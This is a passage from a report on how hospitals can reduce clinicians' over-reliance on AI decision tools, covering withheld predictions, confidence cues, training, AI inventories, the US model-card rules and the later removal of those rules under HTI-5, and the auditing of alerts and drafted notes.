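| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated among patients who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

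Clinicians' accuracy was 62 percent without AI, 50 percent when they saw wrong predictions, and 55 percent when a deferral message replaced those predictions. The seven-point difference between working without AI and getting the deferral message was not statistically significant. Withholding the wrong predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI but did not reduce undertreatment. Out of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians working alone missed 31 and those who got the deferral message missed 42, a statistically significant difference.

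Failing to treat pneumonia with antibiotics may well do more harm than giving them unnecessarily, because untreated pneumonia can be fatal and patients who get antibiotics they didn't need are usually fine.

Clinicians may have treated less when a prediction was blank because they read the blank as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the instructions. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with predictions on the screen came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely causes. If the software shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure becomes the obvious explanation for the patient's breathlessness. An earlier study in wildlife conservation found that deferral reduced the harm from incorrect AI output, but its participants saw either the whole output or none of it, so no remaining prediction could draw their attention.

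Fatigue or hurry may also explain part of the fall, because clinicians always saw the cases without AI first. Neither can explain why withholding the wrong predictions reduced unnecessary treatment but not undertreatment compared with showing them, because both groups saw their cases at the same stage.

Experience with AI may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, undertreatment was only 2 points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points among the 181 who hadn't. The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Still, it would make sense if people who had seen such tools fail were less inclined to infer something from a deferral.

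The trial differs most from hospital use in how the researchers chose which predictions to hide. They used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, which made up about 11 percent of those hidden. A hospital could not choose this way, because the diagnosis is not yet known when clinicians use the tool.

A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied using a second model to audit the first and suppress predictions it rates as poor. They used patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, and found that suppression can improve the combined performance of people and AI. This suggests that deferral is feasible without known diagnoses,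 but existing records can't show how doctors would respond when a prediction is withheld.

A rough calculation shows that clinicians' response to a hidden prediction can determine whether hiding predictions helps. If a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an auditor that hides 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 correct predictions would be respectable. Yet 60 percent of the predictions it hid would be correct, compared with 11 percent in the Michigan trial. If a wrong prediction lowers a clinician's accuracy by 30 percentage points and a correct one raises it by 10, hiding the 60 errors prevents 18 mistakes and hiding the 90 correct predictions causes 9, for a net gain of 9. But clinicians in the Michigan trial may have lost seven points of accuracy when they saw a blank. Over 150 hidden predictions, that loss would cause 10 or 11 more mistakes and wipe out the gain.

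Hospitals that want to try deferral could make the blank harder to misread by displaying "Pneumonia: not assessed, decide separately" instead of an empty line beside two filled ones. The software could also ask for a decision on pneumonia before the clinician moves on. These changes might not solve the problem, because the trial's participants had already confirmed in writing what the blank meant. Hiding predictions without any message would probably be worse, because clinicians using a tool that only raises alerts cannot tell whether an alert was suppressed or the patient is in no danger.

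### Showing how confident the tool is

A confidence signal leaves the output visible and indicates how carefully the clinician should check it. If the signal is accurate, she can spend her time on the doubtful cases and still see correct output that withholding would hide.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a signal. Seventy-two physicians trained in the use of AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 whenever they chose. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

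Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that and 100 percent, and green only if all three models gave 100 percent. The comparison group saw the same recommendations without these cues.

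Reviewers scored the quality of each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing the physician's group. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues may have offset about half of that drop, although the two trials used different models and participants.

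This is probably the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but the 7.6 points are an average over sound and unsound recommendations. If the cues didn't affect scores on the sound ones, they raised scores on the unsound ones by about 15 points. They could also have raised scores on the unsound ones by 20 points and lowered scores on the sound ones by 5, because a red or orange light discouraged physicians from following good advice. A hospital whose software is usually right would get quite different results in these two cases. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, so the accuracy figure, which is very easy to display, may account for most of the improvement.

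Testing with planted errors probably also makes the light look more effective than it would be in practice. When researchers insert a mistake into a recommendation, another language model has a good chance of detecting it. A model's own mistakes are harder for similar models to detect because they learned from much of the same text, and in this design one of the three judges was the model that had written the recommendation. If all three have learned the same false information about a drug, the light will be green, and a clinician would have more reason to accept the error than if there had been no light.

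A hospital should test the light as it would test the tool. It could take a few hundred past recommendations of each colour and count how many were right. If 97 percent of the green ones and 70 percent of the red ones were correct, the colours would be useful, though a clinician should still not dismiss a recommendation just because it is red. If the figures were 92 and 89 percent, the colours would add little useful information.

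### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. The program might ask clinicians for their own answer first, make them wait for the AI's, or show the AI's only on request. A clinician who has already committed to an answer can see when the AI's differs from hers, which gives her a reason to look again. If she sees the AI's answer first, it can shape what she notices, and she may never find out that she would have disagreed.

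In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. Participants tended to trust and prefer the designs they performed worse with, so users may not choose the design that serves them best. Most of the benefit of cognitive forcing went to participants who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The participants weren't treating patients, so the size of any effect on a ward is uncertain.

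Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. The dermatologists who gave up 14 percent of their right answers after seeing wrong advice had all classified the lesion beforehand. Some of the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues also abandoned correct first estimates, though they had made those estimates at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Neither study had a group that saw the AI from the start, so neither can show whether deciding first reduced the errors.

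The Swedish screening trial used a milder form of this remedy, in which radiologists were supposed to finish reading each mammogram before turning on the software's marks. The trial's good results are some evidence that this rule is workable in a busy clinic, but they don't show how much it contributed.

Deciding first may also make clinicians too attached to their own answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved physicians' accuracy if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. This finding is the strongest reason for caution about having clinicians decide first. A doctor who hasn't thought of a rare disease needs the suggestion early, while she is still deciding what to ask and which tests to order. An early answer is less useful, and riskier, for a radiologist judging whether a particular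 nodule is malignant.

Recording a first answer also takes time. At 15 seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would spend 15 minutes a day on it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) examines ophthalmologists' views on measures against anchoring. In many departments, radiologists already read the scan and type a conclusion, so the software could hide its marks until they have typed one. That takes a few seconds. If a hospital asks for an extra form instead, staff in a hurry will probably enter whatever gets them to the AI's answer fastest.

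The remedy doesn't suit every built-in tool. A radiologist can't produce her own version of an image that a network reconstructed, and a nurse can't form an opinion before seeing an alert if the alert is what made her think of the patient. For drafted notes, the closest equivalent is the prompt described earlier, which asks for the patient's main concerns before the draft appears.

### Lectures and practice

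Training can teach clinicians how often a tool is right, so they know how readily to accept its output in general. It can also teach them what the tool's errors look like, which helps them decide about a particular case. A lecturer can state how often the tool is right in one sentence, if the hospital has measured it. Recognising errors is harder to teach by description, because a doctor may know that language models invent facts and still not recognise an invented fact in a fluent paragraph.

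General courses do not seem to be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their 20-hour course.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who were weakest at first gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some would have done better on a second attempt even without AI.

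Students whose accuracy had fallen and those whose accuracy had risen both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They knew it had changed their minds but did not reliably know whether the change was for the better, so practice needs feedback. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the exercise with a teacher-led discussion, in which a student could learn that she had abandoned a correct diagnosis and go back to the sentence that persuaded her. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the lecture or the exercise taught the students.

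There is a good argument for having clinicians practise on known errors, though little direct evidence. If a tool is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a clinician meets ten errors in about 500 ordinary cases and may never hear about most of them. A set of 40 practice cases could include ten errors, with immediate feedback on each. Jabbour and colleagues cite research by Li and Steyvers in which people learned through experience to adjust their trust in an AI. But seeing examples isn't enough by itself. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had seen 50 example cases and still gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

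Practice can also miscalibrate people. A clinician who finds ten errors in 40 practice cases may return to the ward expecting one output in four to be wrong, when the real figure is one in 50, and so reject a lot of good advice. The trainer can reduce this risk by telling trainees that the set contains far more errors than usual, giving the tool's actual accuracy on local patients, and including plenty of outputs that look odd but are right. The errors should come from the hospital's own version of the tool where possible, because invented ones may teach staff to look for the wrong signs.

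Some American hospitals already offer practical training, though not necessarily with planted errors. TechTarget reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt can try a tool on simulated records, and that those at NYU Langone can experiment with new models on anonymous cases in "prompt-a-thons". Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt points out that people in a simulation pay more attention than they can on the ward, because they have set aside an hour and nobody is paging them.

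Hospitals also need a suitable way to measure whether the training works. Mayo Clinic looks at how many clinicians are using a tool repeatedly after 90 days, along with their comments and requests for technical help. Repeated use shows that clinicians have adopted the tool, but it would also be high if a course taught them to accept every output. A better test would give clinicians a new set of right and wrong outputs a few months later and count how many of each they accepted. A hospital could randomly assign half of a department to the lecture and half to the practice cases, and learn within a year which hour of training worked better.

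### The remedies compared

None of these changes has strong evidence from real patients. The ratings in the table refer to clinical use, and "limited" means there is at least one randomised study of clinicians, but with important gaps.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it may increase | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps on images | Perhaps over-reliance, slightly | Over-reliance, if the heatmap reassures without helping to check | Limited; a trial of 457 clinicians found no significant protection from biased models |
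| Step-by-step reasoning | Mainly under-reliance | Over-reliance, if the reader can't check the reasoning | Limited; 101 radiologists, but the model's accuracy differed by format |
| Withholding doubtful output | Over-reliance, especially unnecessary treatment | Omission errors, including undertreatment, and loss of correct output | Limited; a trial of 259 clinicians that used known diagnoses to decide what to hide |
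| Accuracy figure and coloured light | Probably over-reliance | Under-reliance when the light is wrongly red, over-reliance when it is wrongly green | Limited; a trial of 72 physicians with planted errors and a single average result |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, if clinicians cling to a wrong first answer | Weak; an experiment supports it, but not one with clinicians treating patients |
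| Lectures on AI | Uncertain | Uncertain | Weak; trained physicians still followed planted errors, with no untrained group for comparison |
| Practice on known errors with feedback | Potentially both | Under-reliance, if practice makes errors seem more common than they are | Weak; a sound rationale but little direct testing |

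## How do hospitals find and label the AI they run?

A hospital can only test a tool, or train staff to use it, if somebody there knows that the tool contains AI. The hospital may have no complete list of its AI tools, because it acquires them in several ways, many of which don't involve a committee.

Some AI reaches hospitals through vendor updates. A routine release from a record-system vendor may include a new tool that summarizes charts, and the hospital's IT staff may install the release because it also fixes a security problem. Other AI comes built into equipment. A radiology department that buys an MRI scanner may get a neural network that reconstructs the images, and the purchase papers may mention only faster scans.

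Staff can also switch on features that are already installed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme for record systems. Its *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out what systems must do to be certified. One requirement is that a limited set of users can activate decision support, including predictive tools, so a few people can turn on a risk score for thousands of colleagues.

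Some of this software doesn't look clinical. In a letter to federal officials, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Clinics ended up double-booking poor and marginalised patients more often than others. A doctor with two patients booked into one slot might not know that software was involved.

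A hospital may know about a tool but not know much about how it works. In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals about the commercial decision tools they used. Many told his office that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into the vendors' models. The letter reporting these answers doesn't give the number of hospitals, so we can't tell how common this is.

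Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. But people can value transparency without being able to say which items on their own screens come from a model. A hospital could test this with a short quiz that shows clinicians 20 features of their system, ten of which use AI, and asks which ones do. A nurse who marks eight of the ten AI features as AI, but also marks seven of the other ten, is mostly guessing.

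### Building an inventory

The hospital first has to decide what counts as AI. A workable rule is to include any software that learned its behaviour from data, whatever the vendor calls it. Alerts that follow fixed rules can go on a separate list, because there may be so many that the AI would be hard to find among them.

Staff then have to search several places, since each one misses something.

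| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Products sold as AI, and AI modules with their own fee | Features that a vendor adds free to an existing licence |
| Device lists | Scanners, monitors and reading software, with versions | AI functions inside a device that the list names only by model |
| Record-system settings | Scores, alerts, drafting tools and agents that are switched on, and for whom | Tools that run outside the record system |
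| Network traffic | Connections to outside AI services, including unapproved ones | Models that run inside a scanner or on the hospital's own computers |
| Staff in each department | How people actually use a tool | AI that staff don't recognise as AI |

The settings are a good place to start because they show what is running, not just what the hospital bought. Hospitals that work from device lists also need to ask each manufacturer which functions use trained models. Network logs can point to possible AI use but can't confirm it, since an address that belongs to a large cloud company could host almost anything.

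Comparing two searches shows roughly how many tools both missed. Suppose a search of contracts finds 40 tools, a search of settings and device lists finds 30, and 20 tools appear in both. The second search found half of the tools in the contracts. If it also found half of all the tools in the hospital, there are about 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The two searches found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The true total is probably higher, because the method assumes that the searches are independent, and both could easily miss the same tool, such as a free feature inside an old scanner.

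Each use of a tool needs its own entry. If the emergency department and the wards run the same sepsis score with different cut-offs, the share of flags that are correct will differ between them, and they probably need different people in charge. The entry below is for a fictional alert at a fictional hospital.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Early Sepsis Score, a risk score with a pop-up alert |
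| Vendor and contract | Record-system vendor; part of the main licence, which expires in June 2028 |
| Version | 2.3, installed 14 September 2026, a week after the alert went live on version 2.2 |
| Owner | Deputy head of acute medicine; the informatics team handles technical faults |
| Purpose | Prompts a nurse to assess an adult inpatient for sepsis; not for ruling sepsis out |
| Users | Nurses and duty doctors on six medical and surgical wards; off in intensive care, maternity and paediatrics |
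| What users see | A score from 0 to 100, with a pop-up at 20 or above |
| Evidence | Silent run of version 2.2 on the same wards, March to August 2026: 12,000 admissions, 480 with sepsis; 1,800 flagged, 300 of them correctly |
| Known limits | Less reliable before the first blood count; only 30 of the 480 patients with sepsis were under 40 |
| If it fails | Nurses continue routine observations; the owner or the duty informatics lead can switch it off |
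| Last review | 2 September 2026 |
| Next review | 14 December 2026, or sooner if the version, cut-off or wards change |

In the silent run, the alert caught 300 of the 480 patients with sepsis (63 percent), and one flag in six was correct. But those figures are for version 2.2, and the wards now use version 2.3. Anyone who compares the version and evidence rows can see the mismatch, which a nurse couldn't tell from the pop-up. The update may only have corrected a spelling mistake, so the owner needs to ask the vendor what changed. If the model itself has changed, the hospital should stop quoting one in six until it has tested the new version.

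An inventory like this goes out of date quickly unless updating it is part of work that staff already do. The purchasing office can require an entry before it places an order, and the informatics team can require one before it switches on a feature. Engineers can amend the entry when they install new scanner software. A new cut-off, a new group of users or a safety incident should also prompt a review. These steps won't catch changes that a vendor makes to a model on its own servers, because nobody at the hospital installs anything. The hospital depends on the vendor to report those changes, with a yearly check in case it doesn't.

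At three hours per entry, 60 tools would take one person 180 hours, or between four and five weeks. A small hospital might reasonably start with the tools that can change treatment and add the appointment software later, though the San Francisco case is a reason not to wait long.

### Labels where clinicians work

A nurse answering an alert won't stop to open an inventory, so the few facts she needs have to be next to the output. For the fictional sepsis alert, a label could have read, while version 2.2 was running, "AI estimate. About 1 alert in 6 is sepsis. No alert does not rule out sepsis." The label omits the training data and the AUROC because neither would change what she does in the next minute, but it could link to the full inventory entry.

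Other outputs need different labels. A reconstructed image could be labelled with the reconstruction method, so that a radiologist who doubts a smooth patch knows to ask for a version made with an older method. A line at the top of a reordered worklist could state that software set the order and that an unflagged scan may still be urgent. An appointment could be labelled "Booked by software from the X-ray report of 3 May; no clinician has reviewed this." The appointment probably needs its label most, because no clinician had to approve the booking.

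The evidence on whether clinicians read such information is indirect and not very encouraging. In the lung-clot study, even the radiologists who looked at the most alerts moved the cursor over fewer than half of them. Hospital staff close pop-up alerts within about five seconds, enough time to read 20 words at 240 words a minute. Reading a longer label would take more time than clinicians now give to the whole alert, and a label behind a link would probably go unread.

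A label that says only "AI" may not help much either. It could lead a clinician to discount accurate output, and if it appears on half the screen, she will stop noticing it. An accuracy figure is probably more useful because she can use it to judge how often to expect an error. The trial that paired such a figure with a coloured light provides limited support for this.

### Marks on generated text

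A hospital can label a whole note or individual sentences in it. Labeling the whole note is easy but not very informative. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians varied widely in how much they edited the drafts, so the same "Drafted with AI" label would appear on a note that a physician signed without changes and on one that she mostly rewrote.

Marking individual sentences is more useful to the next reader. The record system could store where each sentence came from (software, the physician's typing or an earlier note) and lightly shade the generated ones. In the case of the man with the sore knee, a specialist could then see that software had written "otherwise well" in both the summary and the later note. The software would help more if it also flagged statements with no supporting passage, such as that one.

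These marks show where the text came from, not whether anyone checked it. Shading also becomes less useful as software writes more of the note. If nine sentences in ten are shaded, the shading barely narrows the search for an error, so it might be better to mark only doses, diagnoses and unsupported statements.

A mark identifying AI-written text should stay with the text after the physician signs the note. If the mark is only a colour on the drafting screen, it disappears at signing, just when other people begin to rely on the note. It is also lost when someone copies the text elsewhere.

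### The rise and fall of the federal model card

For nearly two years, an American rule, HTI-1, gave hospitals much of the information they needed for the evidence and limits rows of an inventory. It took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. From January 2025, certified record systems that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about it available to users. These facts, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plan for maintaining it. ONC called the facts source attributes, but most people called the collection a model card.

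According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors could show the card on the screen, put it a few clicks away or link to it elsewhere. They also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information about how they did so.

ONC applied the rule to predictive tools that a vendor supplied as part of its certified product, including tools developed by another company, according to its guidance, also called *Decision support interventions*. The rule would not have covered the neural network in a CT scanner. But it did cover record systems in nearly every hospital, since 99 percent of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

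ONC promoted the cards at first. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors, "show me the source attributes!" On 29 December 2025, the government proposed to abolish the cards.

The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The National Law Review reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 after many commenters objected. ONC kept the criterion for decision support but still removed the model card's source attributes, users' access to them and the vendors' risk-management duties.

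ONC's main reason was that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. Bonta's letter quotes other reasons from the proposal. ONC wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background, and that no public evidence showed that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened an attribute. It added that the expected benefits had not appeared, that technology companies outside the programme could sell similar tools without the same duties, and that the burden held back innovation.

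The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in present value, or about $108 million a year, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes that vendors will invest the savings in new technology rather than directly cut their prices.

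The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, was still evaluating the rule when the rule appeared, but welcomed several of the changes. Groups representing hospitals and doctors had opposed removing the cards. The American Hospital Association (2026) told ONC that its members used the information when buying and introducing tools, and that few other standards provided any. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned that doctors would find it harder to judge whether a tool suited their patients, that their liability costs could rise, and that vendors might charge them for the missing features. The American Academy of Family Physicians (2026), commenting on the proposal as a whole, expected the burden to move from vendors to users.

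Bonta similarly argued that losing the cards would make it much harder for hospitals to look for discrimination in the decision tools they use, which they have a legal duty to do. He wrote that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians struggled to use them.

### Does it matter that clinicians didn't read them?

Low readership of the cards is a fair criticism of part of HTI-1. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that the health department had presented the rule as a way for clinical users to assess algorithms for fairness, validity and safety. If clinical users didn't look at the cards, the rule failed at that. It was probably always too much to expect, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read 31 facts about a model. Vendors that put the cards behind a link may have reduced readership further.

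But a card can be useful even if few clinicians read it, because a committee can act on it for everyone else. Suppose eight committee members spend an hour on an alert's card before the launch, and none of the 2,000 clinicians who later receive the alert opens it. Only 0.4 percent of these people have read the card, but if the committee notices that the vendor tested the tool only on adults, it can keep the tool off the children's ward.

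Clinicians can't act on some of the most important facts at the bedside. Bonta cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of their past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A committee that read "predicts cost" on a card could have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. A committee that knew Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes might have been less impressed by the original model's published accuracy.

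ONC's claim did include administrators, so pointing to committees doesn't fully answer it. But the lack of public evidence is a weak argument, because hospitals have little reason to publish what their committees read. The reports of low engagement came from developers, who stood to save money if the requirement ended. Developers may be able to count clicks on their own screens, but they wouldn't see a committee reading a printout. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, and hospitals don't buy new record software every year.

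Some evidence suggests that committees used the cards. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance at academic medical centres, requires the source attributes on its checklist for new clinical tools. It also says that several major centres adopted the model card format because of the rule, but doesn't name them there. The Coalition for Health AI also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, according to Bonta.

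This evidence shows demand for model cards and some use of them, but it doesn't show that they help. Bonta's inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to supply the cards, so it is better evidence that hospitals needed information than that the cards provided it. ONC correctly said that research on the cards' benefit was missing, and neither Bonta's letter nor the American Hospital Association's cites a study in which hospitals with model cards chose better tools than hospitals without them.

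On balance, the evidence seems to justify dropping the requirement to make the cards available to every clinician, but not the requirement to produce them. A vendor has to know what its model predicts and how well it performed in testing, so writing this down for a purchaser should cost far less than building and maintaining screens to display it. As a compromise, the American College of Physicians suggested that ONC replace the old requirements with ones based on a tool's risk. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which the government could propose before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

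### What a hospital can still demand

HTI-5 ends the requirement for vendors to supply model cards, but vendors can still supply them. According to the National Law Review, ONC has pointed out that vendors can keep a function after certification no longer requires it, so some existing cards may stay in place. However, vendors might stop updating them, and a card that describes version 2.2 could mislead a hospital running version 2.3 more than having no card would.

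Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every model update. For built-in AI, a contract could usefully include these terms:

- The vendor supplies a dated model card for each version before the hospital switches it on.
- The vendor gives 30 days' written notice before it changes a model, its inputs or its default cut-off, and new AI features stay off until the hospital turns them on.
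- The hospital may run each version silently first, and keep the old one running in the background for comparison.
- The hospital can export every output with its time and version number, including scores too low to trigger an alert.
- The marks on generated text stay with it when the hospital exports or copies the record.
- The hospital can switch off an AI feature without losing the rest of the product, and pays less if the vendor breaks these terms.

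A hospital that can't get all of these should probably put the notice of changes first. It can measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients without knowing about the training data, but it won't know to measure again if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. Details of the training data matter more for small groups of patients. The fictional hospital had only 30 patients under 40 with sepsis, too few to test the alert properly for them, so it would have to ask whether the vendor had trained and tested the model on many more.

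Contracts are a weaker protection than a federal rule, because what a hospital gets depends on its bargaining power. A group with 50 hospitals can make disclosure a condition of a large sale. A rural hospital that already keeps all its records in one vendor's system can't credibly threaten to leave over a sepsis score. It has the most leverage at renewal or when the vendor wants it to adopt a new feature. Several small hospitals could negotiate together and ask for the same standard card, which would be less work for the vendor than answering a different questionnaire from each.

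Vendors may charge for the information. Legal 500 reports that ONC responded to a general concern about extra fees by saying that customers probably already pay for the removed functions as part of the overall price, and might now see what each one costs. That is some reassurance to a hospital that can compare vendors, but little to one that can't switch. If a vendor refuses to disclose something, the hospital can write "vendor declined to say" in the inventory. The next person who considers lowering the alert's cut-off will then know that nobody has seen the evidence.

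## How do hospitals audit accuracy and reliance over time?

An inventory entry shows how accurate a tool was when last tested. A hospital has to keep testing the tool to keep that figure current, and it also has to check how clinicians respond to it. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge accuracy across a population from their own experience. The hospital can measure both accuracy and clinicians' responses if it keeps the right records.

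### Following one alert through a log

A useful log lets an auditor reconstruct a single decision months later. The entry below records one alert from the Early Sepsis Score, the fictional tool in the inventory.

| What to record | Entry for this alert |
|---|---|
| Model version | 2.3, with an alert level of 20 |
| Input | Pulse and temperature from 02:05; white cell count from 16:40 the previous afternoon |
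| Output | A score of 27 at 02:10, which triggered a pop-up |
| Who saw it, and when | The night nurse, at 02:31, when she opened the patient's chart |
| What she did | Closed the pop-up after four seconds, giving the reason "already being treated" |
| What changed afterwards | New pulse and blood pressure readings at 02:40; a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics at 06:50 |
| Outcome | Two doctors who later read the chart without seeing the score agreed that the patient had sepsis by 02:00 |

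A monthly count would record this case as one more override. The full entry shows that the alert was right and the nurse's stated reason was wrong, since nobody had ordered antibiotics, so the four-cell table would classify the case as under-reliance. But nine minutes after closing the pop-up, the nurse rechecked the patient's pulse and blood pressure. She may well have gone to the bedside because of the alert and been reassured by the readings. If so, telling nurses to take alerts more seriously would not have helped this patient, but requiring them to repeat the readings an hour later might have.

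The logged times and inputs also matter. The score passed the alert level at 02:10, but the pop-up didn't appear until someone opened the chart 21 minutes later. If the log didn't show when the pop-up appeared, an auditor might blame the nurse for that delay. Without the inputs, nobody could tell that the score used a blood count more than nine hours old.

If the score had been 17, no pop-up would have appeared, and the hospital would have recorded the late treatment as a clinician's oversight. Karraz and Shahin argue that incident reports miss this kind of harm because nothing in them links it to the tool, although they haven't tested the claim. The log therefore needs every score, including those too low to trigger an alert. Scoring 300 inpatients every 15 minutes produces 28,800 entries a day, which is a small amount of data.

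For generated text, the log also has to include the text given to the model. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary tool at UC San Diego Health that used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with one fixed set of instructions. The tool received discharge summaries and doctors' notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics. The notes and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. The tool would have left out an allergy that appeared only in a nurse's note, even with a better model. An auditor who had only the summary might ask for a better model when the hospital needed to change which notes the tool receives.

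### What each method of review misses

Outcome dashboards compare a tool's output with what later happened to patients, and show figures such as the share of flags that were correct each month. They cover every patient and cost little once built. But they depend on how the record defines the outcome, and their figures fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Someone has to decide whether such a drop is due to chance, and hospitals may have nobody to do it. Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, described monitoring in practice as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

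Expert review of a random sample is slower but gives the most trustworthy answer. Reviewers read the chart or scan without seeing the tool's output, reach their own conclusion, and then compare the two. The main difficulty is finding cases the tool missed. In the fictional hospital's silent run, 180 of the 10,200 patients without a flag had sepsis, so a random sample of 100 of their charts would contain about two cases and take nearly 17 hours to review at ten minutes a chart. Reviewers would find more by reading extra charts from patients who scored just below the alert level or went to intensive care unexpectedly. They would have to give those charts less weight when estimating the overall rate, because they deliberately chose patients more likely to have sepsis.

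For drafted text, hospitals can calculate edit distance, which is how much typing it would take to turn the draft into the signed version. Like the share of words changed in the UC Davis pilot, edit distance doesn't show whether a clinician caught the errors that matter. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave an example at the workshop where Lee spoke. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting that means changing one word out of roughly a thousand in a note of UCSF's average length, 5,961 characters.

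A large edit distance can mislead too. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that part herself helps her think. An auditor could easily mistake her rewrites for evidence of bad drafts. UCSF's monitoring platform tracks edits to the patient's history separately from edits to the plan, which helps because a fall in editing is more worrying in the plan. A hospital could also count changes to drugs, doses and diagnoses separately from changes of style, but it would still miss the errors that clinicians didn't correct.

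Override reasons are meant to record why a clinician rejected an output, but a busy nurse may choose whichever one closes the pop-up fastest. A hospital can test this by taking 50 overrides marked "already being treated" and counting how many of those patients had a relevant order at the time. If 45 did, the reason is informative, but if only 20 did, staff are often choosing it just to close the pop-up. The hospital could also reorder the menu and check whether the most common choice changes to whatever is now at the top, which would mean staff aren't reading the list.

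### User reports at a Brussels hospital

User reports, the fifth method, work worst once a tool has become routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs on the hospital's own computers and opens inside the Epic record. It answers clinicians' questions from the patient's chart, other hospitals' letters and medical literature, with links to its sources. Clinicians can rate each answer, choose a reason such as "omission" and add a comment. The project team sorts the reports as they arrive and reviews them at monthly meetings.

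| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
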